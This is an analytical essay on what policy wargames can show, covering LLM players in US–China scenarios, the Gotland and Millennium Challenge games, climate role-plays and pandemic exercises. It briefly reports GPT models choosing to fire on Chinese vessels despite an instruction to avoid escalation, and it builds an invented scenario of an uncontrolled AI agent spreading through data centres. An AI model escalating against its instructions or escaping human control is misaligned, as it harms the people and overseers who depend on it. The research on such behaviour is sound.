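Lamparth and colleagues' results suggest that both the model and its instructions affect the outcome. Given the same instructions, GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on Chinese vessels, which suggests a difference in the models themselves. When the researchers added the President's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. That priority was third on the list, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships.

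People also use training to explain opposite behaviours. Panda and Reddie think it makes models escalate, while Wolfe thinks that learning from a broad body of writing helps explain why the AI playing Russia was too reasonable. Either may be right about a given model in a given game, but an explanation that fits both escalation and restraint can't predict which one a model will show.

Researchers could separate the causes by running several models through one scenario, with and without an explicit objective, and with free moves and a menu. Differences that remain when every model has the same objective and format would point to the models as the cause. A human control group would show whether either version of the AI behaves like people. Running one model more often would not separate the causes. A thousand identical endings would lower the limit in the earlier table to 0.3%, but only for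 that model with that prompt. The wargamers compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight every time.

Until somebody does this work, an AI rival's answer to an offer of cooperation mostly reflects how the exercise's organisers set it up. If they tell an AI playing China to win control of Taiwan, engagement will probably fail, and if they give the AI no objective, engagement may succeed too easily. Organisers should try more than one set of instructions and publish them with the results.

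The wargamers also want to study how AI players themselves behave, since they expect teams of people and AI systems to make more of the strategic decisions in future. For that purpose, an unusual AI decision is useful even if no human would have made it. It misleads only when organisers present it as what Moscow or Beijing would do.

### What an exercise can support

A single run can show that knowledgeable people might choose a certain course when given certain information, which is useful if officials have assumed that nobody would. The run shows much less about whether that course would work, because the organisers decide the consequences of the players' choices.

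The safest conclusion to draw from an exercise is that a plan has a gap, because people can check it without the game. If no player knows whom to call at another ministry, the organisers can look for a contact list the next morning. One run is enough to reveal a gap, and it doesn't matter much whether the scenario was likely or the players were typical. A smooth exercise is much weaker evidence that a plan works, since a different crisis might have exposed a gap.

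An exercise can support a claim about how often something happens only if many independent groups play it, and even then the claim holds only for people like the players in a situation like the scenario. A well-run experiment might show that a hotline reduces retaliation among such groups by a third. It cannot show how likely retaliation is in an actual crisis, because nobody knows how likely a crisis like the scenario is.

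Exercises are least reliable for predicting what a real government would do. A rare check on this comes from SAFE, a game that RAND ran six times in 1962, in which teams planned American and Soviet nuclear forces for the coming decade. Brown and Paxson's *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (1975) compared those plans with the forces the two countries later built. The main reasons for the differences included changes of policy and new technology that nobody had foreseen. RAND never meant SAFE as a forecast, and its teams planned rationally, without the delays and quarrels of real bureaucracies. But AI exercises also depend on guesses about policy and technology. Beijing's record in past agreements is better evidence of how it would treat a new one than exercises in which people play its leaders.

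Organisers of AI exercises can repeat Brown and Paxson's check much sooner, because many of their scenarios are set only a year or so ahead. They could write down before play which government actions they expect in that time, ask players to do the same after play, and score both lists when the date arrives.

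## Can trying options that officials normally rule out lead to better policy?

An exercise can reveal options that planners left out. Some are missing because nobody in the department has thought of them, and others are familiar but nobody will propose them because they would break a law, anger an ally or end a career. Helping a hostile government make its AI safer is usually the second kind, and the arguments for trying it in a game differ from the arguments for looking for new ideas.

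The best-known argument is that games can raise possibilities that analysts would not think of on their own. In a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes, Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think. An opponent with different aims and knowledge may do one of those things. Schelling considered this the one quality that separates games from ordinary analysis. Games also motivate people and help them remember facts, but he saw no reason in principle why careful thought could not produce their other insights.

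A whole group can share a blind spot, though. According to Macmillan's *Game Changer*, a book chapter on gaming nuclear crises, Admiral Chester Nimitz said the Naval War College had played out the Pacific war so often that little in it surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, which nobody at the college had imagined.

Schelling's list matters less for options that officials already know and reject. For these, a game gives players cover to try policies they would not yet want to be responsible for proposing. It also shows how someone playing the other side responds. The writer of a memo can claim that Iran would take an offer of warning data as a sign of goodwill, and a reader who likes the idea has little reason to doubt it. In a game, the person playing Iran has to answer the offer, and may suspect a trap or demand an end to sanctions first. That answer cannot settle what Tehran would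 do, but it gives the memo's writer an objection to deal with.

Officials sometimes refuse to play. American policy was that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon, and *Game Changer* describes how some officials resisted games that assumed it had one. They thought planning for something their policy was meant to prevent was a waste of time, and some suspected the game was the first sign of a change in policy. The chapter then combines several such games into one story. In it, the Israeli team asks what Washington means by its promise to take "all measures necessary", and the American team cannot say because the two allies have never discussed it. The player acting as president demands to know why nobody prepared better options while Iran was building its bomb.

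In that story, refusing to discuss the subject left two allies unprepared. The games began by assuming that prevention had failed, so they could not show that it would. Since the chapter blends several games, readers cannot tell how often the allies had this problem.

### The Gotland treaty

The Military Conflict Institute, a small American think tank, has run a series of games called Forbidden Options. Its members noticed that large military exercises seldom let players depart from the script, because a command stages them for specific goals. The institute therefore began using its twice-yearly meetings to play out scenarios and decisions that official channels do not normally address. *Wargamers explore 'forbidden options'* (2015), an article in the magazine of the professional society INFORMS, describes the second game. Russell Vane, who moderated that game, wrote the article with Doug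 Samuelson.

The institute held the game in Alexandria, Virginia, in October 2014. It lasted about six hours, which represented eight days in late October 2016, just before an American presidential election. Players represented Russia, the United States, Sweden, Germany, Poland, Norway, the Baltic states, Britain, France, NATO and the US military's European Command, and another group represented the United Nations and everyone else. They could negotiate privately in three side rooms. The white cell ensured that no plan worked perfectly and that nobody had complete and accurate information.

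Russia opened by demanding shared access to Gotland, a Swedish island in the Baltic Sea, and the right to build a naval port there. Sweden refused. Russia then claimed that a fishing boat and its crew had disappeared on the island, and demanded to search for them. Sweden refused but offered to search itself. Russia said it had picked up radio signals from American special forces on Gotland. Sweden denied that any such unit existed, and the United States claimed somebody had stolen the radio equipment elsewhere. Norway and the Baltic states moved forces into position to help Sweden, while the United States urged calm and NATO deliberated to little effect.

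Meanwhile, in the side rooms, the Russian team proposed a secure railway to Kaliningrad, a Russian port on the Baltic with no land connection to the rest of Russia. The team preferred a tunnel under Belarus and southern Lithuania, and the Europeans largely accepted the proposal. Germany agreed to pay for the Lithuanian section if German firms led the engineering. The Baltic states wanted a development programme and a new bank in Latvia, and the other Europeans agreed.

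The game began with an attempt to seize an island and ended with a railway treaty signed by nine countries, but not the United States. Russia promised to respect Swedish sovereignty over Gotland. Sweden promised to share surveillance information equitably with Russia and NATO, something few Swedish officials could have proposed in their jobs. Germany would receive $10 billion in preferential business in Russia and the right to compete for another $100 billion.

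The game's most useful idea for the region's defenders was that a threat to one place may be a way of getting something in another. The Russian team threatened several weak points and then "settled" for the one it wanted most. One of its members said afterwards that he hoped the real Russians would not come up with anything this good. Officials can follow up this idea even if they don't trust the game. Whenever Moscow makes a demand in the Baltic, they can list what else it wants there.

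The Russian players also disagreed among themselves. One wanted to add a demand that the world price oil in roubles instead of dollars. The other two feared, correctly, that this would wreck the deal. One of them also thought that Russia's ruling elite would lose from it, since people who earn dollars from oil can buy more at home when the rouble falls. A memo that treats Russia as a single actor would probably leave this out.

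The treaty is much weaker evidence that such a deal would be good policy. The institute played the scenario only once, so by the arithmetic used above for repeated runs, up to 95% of similar groups might have ended the game differently. The players themselves judged the game remarkably realistic, and the moderator helped to report that judgement. Players also admitted that economic consequences were hard to predict, yet most of the treaty consists of economic promises.

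Threats also played a large part in the agreement. The Russian team had hinted at what could happen if it stopped oil and gas deliveries to Europe, and its task force was still sailing towards Gotland when the parties reached agreement. The Baltic players had offered to host the foreign ministers in Riga and had secretly wired the building with explosives to kill them all if the talks failed. Norway had helped to calm the crisis by threatening to sacrifice three or four of its ships to block the Russians. Calling this a success for engagement would require explaining why a government that gained a railway by threatening its neighbours would not threaten them again.

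Play stopped once the players had agreed on the text, so nobody found out whether Russia would have kept its word. Russia had already broken its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders by seizing Crimea seven months before the game. In 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine and cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024. A Russian promise about Gotland was less reliable than the players assumed in their bargain, though none of this proves that Russia would have broken a treaty that gave it what it wanted.

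### One company, three strategies

Gotland had one German team, so the organisers could not see whether another group of Germans would have refused to pay. Mark Chussil, a consultant who runs business simulations, used a design that avoids this problem. He writes in *I Didn't Know You Could Do That* that a large European drug company wanted help with its strategy for launching a product. Some groups of its managers played competitors, and three separate groups played the company itself. The managers thought their strategy was fairly clear and asked why they needed three groups, but the groups came up with three very different strategies. The game took one day.

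Chussil concludes that the company had been about to fine-tune an "obvious" strategy without knowing it had alternatives. That seems fair, but he does not say which strategy the company chose or how the launch went, and he was describing his own product. The case shows that competent people with the same facts could defend different strategies, but not which one was best.

His other example shows why a new option may not be a good one. In a simulation of a bomb attack on a bridge, with a derailed train carrying chlorine, 100 experts voted anonymously on what the mayor and other officials should do. They were never close to unanimous, and on one question they split almost evenly between four choices. If one of those choices was clearly the best, about 75 of the experts missed it. Adding a fifth choice could have led them to a better answer or to another wrong one.

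Organisers of an AI exercise could still copy both ideas easily. Three teams could play the home government against the same rival, each writing down what it would offer Beijing before seeing the others' answers. An anonymous vote would also show whether an excluded option has support that people won't voice in front of colleagues. Chussil suggests an even simpler method, asking people what they would do if their first choice were ruled out.

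### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also remove an option after a player has used it. The most famous case is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002. Congress had required it, and more than 13,500 service members took part. According to US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, its purpose was to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on better information and new technology. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, gives the most detailed account from both sides in *Millennium Challenge*.

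Blue, an American team of 350 people, faced Red, a team of 90 that most people understood to represent Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. On the eve of the exercise, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said that it was free play and that Red could win.

Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper knew that Red's leaders could not accept it, so he decided to strike first. When the American fleet came within range, Red launched missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the ships. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

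Kernan had real troops waiting at bases across the United States, and they had only a 36-hour window to practise a landing. He told the white cell to refloat the ships. Later the white cell forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft, ordered it to put its air defences in the open, and refused to let it use chemical weapons. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days.

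Van Riper set out his objections in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The white cell counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and he says it reached this figure by working out how many ships Blue needed to carry on. From 29 July, he writes, the white cell "built backward" most encounters between the two sides from the result it wanted. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report, as quoted by Zenko, that the white cell constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

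Refloating the ships was defensible. Thousands of people had cleared three weeks for the exercise, and ending it after ten minutes would have wasted their time. Blue also learned from the attack and fended off later ones, and its commander, General B. B. Bell, went on to set up at least 20 red teams. The organisers went wrong afterwards, when senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. They could have reported the first battle as a loss and the rest as practice. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say that the command's credibility never recovered, although Anderson was on the Red team and is not a neutral source.

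The organisers also shut out diplomacy. Van Riper writes that Blue rebuffed every overture and ceasefire offer from Red's commander, and turned down an offer by Red's government to arrange a withdrawal from disputed islands. He accepted that talks could not succeed, since the exercise needed a war, but he saw no reason to prevent them from starting. Two failed attempts to open discussions were among his reasons for attacking first, though the attack is often remembered as a failure of imagination about tactics.

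The white cell later told Van Riper that Blue had run many information operations but that somebody had failed to pass them on to him, and some diplomatic messages may not have reached him either. Still, in a test of engagement, a ruling like Kernan's could easily work in the other direction. If the player representing a hostile government made a generous offer, the white cell could also call that out of character, and the option would disappear without anybody having argued against it. The organisers should have to give evidence for such a ruling and record it in the after-action report.

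They should also let other people read the report. In an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, the journalist Nate Jones says he asked for Van Riper's document in 2013 and received it, with parts removed, eleven years later. In the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), Jones says the document's findings foreshadowed problems that American forces met in Iraq. It would have been more useful in 2002, when officials were planning that war.

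### Costs that players do not pay

A game that lets players try options officials normally rule out also removes the pressures that would stop a real government, some of which exist for good reasons. In the Gotland game, the tunnel needed to pass through Belarus, which did not sign the treaty and had no team. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Russia that year, but the INFORMS article does not mention them. Nobody played the German parliament, which would have had to find the money.

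Public opinion was also missing from Millennium Challenge. Van Riper thought that the exercise's invented news service mostly repeated Blue's view, so Blue's commanders did not have to consider how the American or foreign public would react. When two role-playing reporters who sympathised with Red asked awkward questions, Blue excluded them from its briefings. Van Riper expected a real government to face serious consequences for doing this, but Blue faced none in the game.

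Most AI scenarios about engagement would involve large legal and domestic obstacles. Sending safety tools to a government under sanctions might break export laws. Warning that government about a weakness might reveal information that an ally supplied in confidence. Organisers could put a lawyer and a legislator in the room, but if the lawyer says early in the session that an option is illegal, the players will drop it and learn nothing. It would be better to let them play the option through before the lawyer and the legislator work out what it would require. The after-action report could then list each law, budget and alliance agreement that would have to change. Options that still look good after that review deserve a proper study.

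Organisers who favour engagement can also steer players towards it. They can choose someone agreeable to play the rival, describe the deal in more detail than its alternatives, or end the game at the signing ceremony. People who attend a session called Forbidden Options are probably already hoping for an unusual ending. RAND's two Cold War Games suggest how much a game's design can determine its outcome. Organisers can honestly report a surprising deal as a discovery only if the players could also have refused it.

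### A constructed example: sharing a warning

In an invented example, an AI agent that nobody controls is spreading through data centres in many countries. One government, the sender, has learned to recognise it. Thousands of copies are running in a state of concern, the recipient, and they keep reinfecting the sender's hospitals and power companies. The recipient's government could shut those copies down if it knew where to look. Whether the sender should share its warning data is similar to a question that officials in the European exercises left open.

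Suppose that the sender expects an amount of harm, *D*, if it says nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the recipient acts on the data, *H* the harm to the sender that this would avoid, and *L* the expected loss from what the recipient learns. The recipient might learn about a flaw it can attack, for example, or how the sender gathers intelligence. If the sender shares the data, its expected harm is *D* − *p* × *H* + *L*. That is less than *D* when

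*p* × *H* > *L*.

*D* drops out, so a frightening emergency is not in itself a reason to share. Only the harm that the recipient can prevent counts. If the recipient would have found the agent a day later without help, *H* is just the damage the agent would do in that day.

Dividing by *H* shows that sharing is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *L* / *H*. If the recipient could avoid $10 billion of harm and the expected loss is $0.6 billion, sharing is worthwhile when the chance is above 6%. The sender does not need to trust the recipient, or even think that it will probably help.

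The sender can also choose how much to share.

| What the sender shares | *p* | *H* | *L* | Lowest *p* at which sharing pays | Expected gain (*p* × *H* − *L*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses of infected machines in the recipient's country | 20% | $6bn | $0.1bn | 2% | $1.1bn |
| The addresses and a way to recognise the agent | 30% | $10bn | $0.6bn | 6% | $2.4bn |
| Both, and the software flaw that the agent exploits | 40% | $12bn | $3.5bn | 29% | $1.3bn |

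On these figures, the sender should share the addresses and the method of recognition but keep the flaw to itself until it has repaired its own systems. If every *p* is half as high as the sender thought, this middle package is still the best, with an expected gain of $0.9 billion. The first package has an expected gain of $0.5 billion, and sharing everything now has an expected loss of $1.1 billion. Officials who argue only about whether to share could easily miss the middle package.

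An exercise can help most in estimating *L*, and it hardly needs a scenario. Organisers can give a realistic package to technical specialists who do not know where the data came from, and allow them two days to identify the source or turn the flaw into an attack. If they succeed, the recipient's specialists probably could too, but the package may still be dangerous if they fail, since the recipient may have other information to combine with it. The specialists cannot determine whether the recipient's government would use what it learned, which requires a judgement about that government.

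An exercise can show why a country might ignore a warning, but not how likely it is to do so. Someone playing the country's security chief might suspect a trick to make it switch off its own data centres. The sender could then add evidence that the country can check on its own machines, which might make it considerably more likely to act. But if 12 of 20 teams act on the warning, that does not mean the real government has a 60% chance of doing so. Its past behaviour is a better guide. In March 2024 the United States warned that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow, and President Putin likened the Western warnings to blackmail. Days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there.

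The third term, *H*, is mostly a technical matter. Engineers can study how fast the agent spreads and how much reinfection comes from the recipient's territory, and diplomats will not improve on their estimate. But diplomats may notice costs and benefits that belong in the calculation. Breaching a promise to an ally would add to *L*. A recipient of a useful warning might send one back in the next emergency, a benefit the formula leaves out.

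Organisers could test whether the option is worth having on the menu by running an experimental wargame in which only some teams see sharing the warning listed among their possible responses. All teams should be free to write in their own ideas. If 10% of teams thought of sharing unprompted and 40% chose it when it was listed, the organisers would need about 32 teams with each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third set of teams should receive a different extra option, such as asking a neutral country for help, because any addition to a menu may attract attention.

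An option's popularity with the teams would not show whether it was good policy, so the organisers would test every team's final plan against the same prepared replies, in which the recipient acts on the warning, ignores it or exploits the data. Assessors who did not know which menu a team had seen would estimate the damage under each reply. The organisers should publish the results for each reply separately, because averaging them would mean assuming how likely each reply is, which the exercise cannot measure. An official who thinks the recipient will probably exploit the data and one who thinks it will help could then use the same results to see how much damage a plan would do if they were wrong.

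Whoever sets the rules for damage could still decide the answer in advance, since sharing will look good in every run if the rules assign little damage to exploitation. One safeguard is to have a supporter of sharing write the rules for half the runs and an opponent write them for the other half. If teams with sharing on their menu do better under both sets of rules, the department has good reason to include it in its planning. If many teams without it on their menu add it themselves, officials whose own drafts never mention it should ask why.

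## Do exercises change how officials think and decide?

Organisers usually hope that an exercise will help players think and decide better in a real crisis, as well as produce new policy options. Players may enjoy a session, learn facts from it, change their attitudes, make different choices afterwards or get a policy changed. Each of these effects is harder to demonstrate than the one before, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. For example, a minister may enjoy an exercise but make the same decisions she would have made without it.

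### Enjoyment and knowledge

*Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024) studied career officers taking courses at the US Naval War College. Instructors in about half of 17 seminars chose to add War at Sea, a game in which two teams plan and fight a naval campaign such as the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf. Before the lessons, 98 students ranked eight ways of learning, and 35 of them then played. The number of players who ranked games and similar exercises in their top three rose from 14 (40%) to 27 (77%). Opinion hardly changed among the 63 students who did not play, although only 27 of them answered the second survey.

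The players also rated the game an average of 4.6 out of 5 for being enjoyable or engaging. This matters to organisers, because officials who feel an exercise wasted their time will not come back. But people are poor judges of what they have learned. Rosen and Kerr cite research by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues on a Harvard physics class, where students thought they had learned less from active lessons although tests showed they had learned more. The officers may also have misjudged what was useful. They ranked playing as the most useful part of the exercise and the debriefing as the least useful, but according to most research on educational games, players learn most in the debriefing. Rosen and Kerr leave open whether the officers or the researchers are wrong. The answer matters for a two-hour AI exercise, where the debriefing is the easiest part to cut.

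Test scores are better evidence of learning than opinions are. In an earlier study, Rosen and Kerr asked students objective questions about Leyte Gulf, and those who had played the game did better than they had before it and better than classmates who had not played. But the players also spent about six more hours on the battle, on top of the ordinary lessons, and their instructors, who had volunteered to use the game, may have been more enthusiastic teachers. Adam Wunische's comparison, which Rosen and Kerr also cite, suggests that simulations help students retain what they learn. His students learned whether they had a lecture or a simulation, but only those in the simulation retained the material.

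If that holds for officials, an exercise is a good way to teach facts they will need much later, but a briefing is faster and sufficient for facts they need next week. Players may also remember things the organisers made up, and an AI scenario has no historical record to check them against.

Players at the War College tended to agree, with an average of 4 out of 5, that their opinion of the strength of Japan's plan had changed. Rosen and Kerr take this to mean that the players better appreciated the constraints on Japan, which instructors said students had previously overlooked. An official who plays a rival government may similarly notice its limits for the first time, provided that the organisers have represented those limits accurately.

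### Attitudes

The largest studies of attitudes concern World Climate, a role-play in which people negotiate a climate agreement. Six delegations, including the United States, China and India, pledge to change their emissions, and the facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model that immediately shows the expected warming. The first round of pledges typically leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, far above the goal. Players then ask why their pledges achieved so little, and negotiate again.

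Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants in total. Most were students or educators, and the sessions lasted between an hour and a half and three hours. The results are effect sizes, which put different questions on a common scale. An effect size is the average score after the session minus the average score before it, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

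*d* = (*M*after − *M*before) / √((*s*after² + *s*before²) / 2)

For example, the average score on how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 0.33 to 0.50 out of 1. The standard deviation was about 0.49, so the effect size is 0.17 / 0.49, or about 0.35.

| What the surveys measured | Effect size |
| --- | --- |
| Feelings of urgency about climate change | 0.38 |
| Knowledge of its impacts | 0.35 |
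| Understanding of how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.35 |
| Intention to act | 0.28 |
| Knowledge that people cause it | 0.27 |
| Feelings of hope | 0.20 |

By convention, an effect of 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect here was 0.38, which is respectable for a session lasting one afternoon. It means that the average player felt more urgency after the session than roughly 65% of players had felt before it.

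Chance probably does not explain the changes, since Rooney-Varga and colleagues set a much stricter threshold to allow for their 104 statistical tests. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Only 42% of participants were new to the game and returned two nearly complete surveys that the researchers could match. If the other 58% did not change, the effect on urgency across all participants would be about 0.16. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions, and players may have given the answers they thought the team wanted. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on a lecture or a film. Players answered the second survey between a few minutes and several days after the session, so the study did not measure what remained a year later.

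People whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to report a stronger intention to act and a stronger wish to learn, but larger gains in knowledge were not associated with either. If this pattern holds for officials, organisers who want action should care about how a session feels as well as how accurate it is. However, a frightening scenario built on a mistake might motivate people just as well as a sound one.

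World Climate also seems to reach people who start out sceptical. In the 2018 study, Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets gained at least as much as those who supported regulation. *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action through the World Climate Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,080 participants in the United States. People who valued individual freedom, competition and clear social hierarchies began with less knowledge and urgency than people who valued equality and interdependence, but gained more of both. Their general values also shifted substantially towards the other group's.

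Part of the difference may arise because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise. The shift in values is more surprising, because people's outlook on society usually takes years to form. A change after one session may reflect the players' mood that day. If the change lasts, exercises are a more powerful tool than most organisers claim, and organisers ought to tell players in advance what the session is meant to persuade them of.

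The same problem complicates any survey of AI exercises. Officials who accept an invitation to a session on catastrophic AI risks are probably already worried about them. A survey may show little change among them even if the exercise would have a large effect on colleagues who did not attend.

### Choices

Surveys of intentions do not show what people later do. *Gaming the unknown*, a study of 55 university students, comes a little closer. The students planned a region's adaptation to climate change over five simulated decades, with environmental and political shocks along the way, and increasingly favoured strategies that planners could adjust later. A change in how people approach a decision is more useful than a change in how worried they are, but these were students making decisions within a game.

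RAND's social scientists ran their Cold War Game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior officers from the US State Department played in the last round, and all 13 players spent practically all their working time on it for a month. In 1958 W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that people who had called for bold policies in classrooms and publications usually became cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves. He added that players "tended to judge foreign policy decisions in the real world differently" afterwards. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* treats this as evidence of a lasting effect.

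Davison's account is thin evidence because he was describing colleagues and did not measure their views before and after. He also had an interest in the method, since he went on to direct a similar game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The best illustration of his point comes from MIT, where a graduate student and committed Democrat played the United States. At the end he burst out that for the first time in his life he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican Secretary of State. Whether that sympathy lasted is unknown.

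Of 77 people who answered a question about their emotional involvement after games at MIT, 64.9% reported that it was "extreme" or "intense". Reid Pauly studied 26 of the MIT games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Players seldom argued that using them would be immoral and talked more about deterrence, practicality and reputation. Those with government or military experience were more reluctant than others to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's work shows how players behaved in the games, but he could not say whether playing had made them more cautious.

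The evidence on AI games is less direct. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they had evaluated players of Intelligence Rising and would publish the results separately. Their paper on the 43 games instead draws on a structured interview with the three senior facilitators, who were asked, among other things, how running the game had changed their own views. The facilitators observed almost 200 hours of play, but they are badly placed to judge whether players later behaved differently at work. RAND's lists of missing capabilities have a similar limit, because they record what players wanted during the simulated crisis.

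### Policy

The clearest case of a game preceding a policy comes from 1998. In March, the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism. On 10 April, President Clinton held a special cabinet meeting on the subject, and he then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. Perla and McGrady (2011) recount this in *Why Wargaming Works* because Clinton had also been reading *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack. According to the journalists whose book they quote, the novel affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources.

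Perla and McGrady think that the game reinforced the novel's influence. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, credits the novel with prompting the national stockpile of medical supplies and doesn't mention the game. Nobody can now separate the two influences, and an administration worried enough to play the game might have asked for the money anyway. In both accounts, a story moved a president when official reports had not. Clinton also asked US intelligence experts how credible the book was, and officials should make the same kind of check after a vivid exercise.

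Evidence over longer periods is more mixed. Perla and McGrady's main example of success is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which they say helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. This is plausible, and Admiral Nimitz agreed. But the effect of the games is hard to isolate, because the same officers also took part in large annual exercises at sea and there was no similar navy without games for comparison. The Navy's programme also had advantages that a single AI session lacks. Its officers played repeatedly over many years, against an opponent the Navy expected to fight, and some of them later commanded the fleets.

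Perla and McGrady's example of failure is a hurricane exercise. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the US government's disaster response, simulated a storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and FEMA's response was notoriously poor. The exercise may still have taught the right lessons, since its scenario closely matched Katrina. But after an exercise reveals a problem such as a shortage of transport, governments still have to write plans, agree on who pays and buy equipment, and 13 months is a short time to do that.

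The pandemic exercises held before COVID-19 had a similar fate. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. The draft report, dated that October, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist who designs and plays wargames, writes that several such games "eerily predicted" the events of the pandemic and the government's policy problems, and calls them "an ironic historical footnote".

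He blames the poor connection between the games and the people with power. In his view, organisers too often invite the same players, relax once the game is over, and issue bland findings that nobody remembers. He suggests replacing a line such as "logistics were an issue" with the story of a commander whose offensive stalled for lack of supplies. He also suspects that some of the pandemic events were guided discussions in which nobody had to make decisions or face consequences.

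Better storytelling might have helped, but that explanation suits Dougherty, who makes wargames. A less flattering possibility is that officials understood the findings and decided to spend the money elsewhere. Masks and spare hospital capacity cost money every year, while a pandemic might not come for decades. An organiser who wants officials to act on a finding needs a named official, a deadline and a budget, which a more gripping report would not provide.

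Anderson (2022), who had been one of the Pentagon's most senior policy officials, writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that most civilian leaders in national security rarely or never take part in high-level simulations. He says that a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays the senior civilian, and so gets the practice instead. Congress has tried to fix this for nuclear exercises. A defence law for 2022 requires the Pentagon's policy chief and the second-ranking military officer to join the annual exercises of the command that controls US nuclear forces, for ten years. It only encourages the President's national security adviser to join.

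### How a game could change a mind, and how it could mislead

Perla and McGrady attribute the power of games to emotion and experience. They expect a game to affect the brain more as real events do than reading a story does, because players make decisions and have to live with the results. They call this "synthetic experience". In one experiment they cite, students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president, although they already knew he was. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". At most it suggests that a story can briefly disturb a belief, which is a much smaller effect than changing a minister's judgement.

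If they are right, though, false experience should affect people in the same way as true experience, and they say that players absorb what happens in a game "for good or ill". Suppose an official thinks a rival government would probably ignore a warning about a dangerous AI agent, but in the game the person playing that government acts on it. The official now clearly remembers the warning working, and may trust that memory more than a dull report on how the real government treated earlier warnings.

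The timing of decisions after a game therefore matters. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the MIT games, compared leaving one to "coming out of a deep sleep after a particularly vivid dream", and said the emotion took time to wear off. Dougherty, by contrast, says a good game produces a burst of energy that fades quickly, so organisers should take its story to the right audience at once. Both can be right about different results. Officials should draw up a missing contact list the next morning, while people still care about it, but wait a week or two before revising their opinion of a foreign government.

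Anderson argues that leaders should practise deciding quickly and with poor information, because a nuclear crisis leaves no time to learn how the weapons and alert levels work. In his example, moving bombers to safety makes military sense, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack just when political leaders are trying to calm things down. Someone who has already met that dilemma in an exercise will probably recognise it sooner. Anderson accepts that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of a real crisis.

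However, practice does not necessarily make a leader cautious. Anderson notes that Vladimir Putin has repeatedly overseen exercises of Russia's nuclear forces, once just before he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Practice also does not always prepare people for something new. The Naval War College team behind Urban Outbreak 2019, one of the pandemic games, reported that players became argumentative and physically uncomfortable when parts of the scenario did not match their previous experience. Some then ignored useful resources and guidance, even when other experts in the room vouched for the scenario. Officials who had rehearsed one kind of AI crisis many times could react the same way to a different kind, because the rehearsals would have become part of their experience.

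Exercises can also give people a shared vocabulary. Players of War at Sea strongly agreed that they understood their course's concepts better after using them in the game than after reading and discussing them. An official who has heard colleagues argue over whether an AI incident counts as a crisis will at least know that they define the word differently. But people may end up using only the game's categories. A committee that had learned from Robot Insurgency to blame an attack on China, terrorists or a rogue agent might be slow to notice an attack that involved two of them.

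Finally, exercises help players get to know each other. The War College students gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to the statement that the game had strengthened their connection with classmates. For agencies that rarely talk, as in Malaysia's exercise, this could be the most practical benefit. But these contacts are lost as people change jobs. If a quarter of officials move each year, the chance that both people in a pair are still in their posts is 56% after one year (0.75 × 0.75) and 32% after two. At that rate, nearly half of the working relationships formed in the hurricane exercise would have gone by the time Katrina arrived. Organisers who want the contacts to last should link posts as well as people, and repeat the session about once a year.

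Contacts made at exercises can also narrow debate. Dougherty complains that wargames draw on a small and mostly male defence community, and that organisers let players talk about what allies or other departments would do without inviting anyone from them. People who meet repeatedly at AI exercises may come to agree with each other and treat their agreement as evidence.

### A fair test with serving officials

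None of the studies described here randomly assigned serving officials to play or not to play, though such a test would not be difficult to design. Organisers could sign up a large group and draw lots to decide who plays this month and who plays in three months. Before the second group's turn, everybody would write a short recommendation on a crisis different from the one in the game. Assessors who did not know who had played would judge whether each recommendation considered more than one explanation, kept options open and named the people to call.

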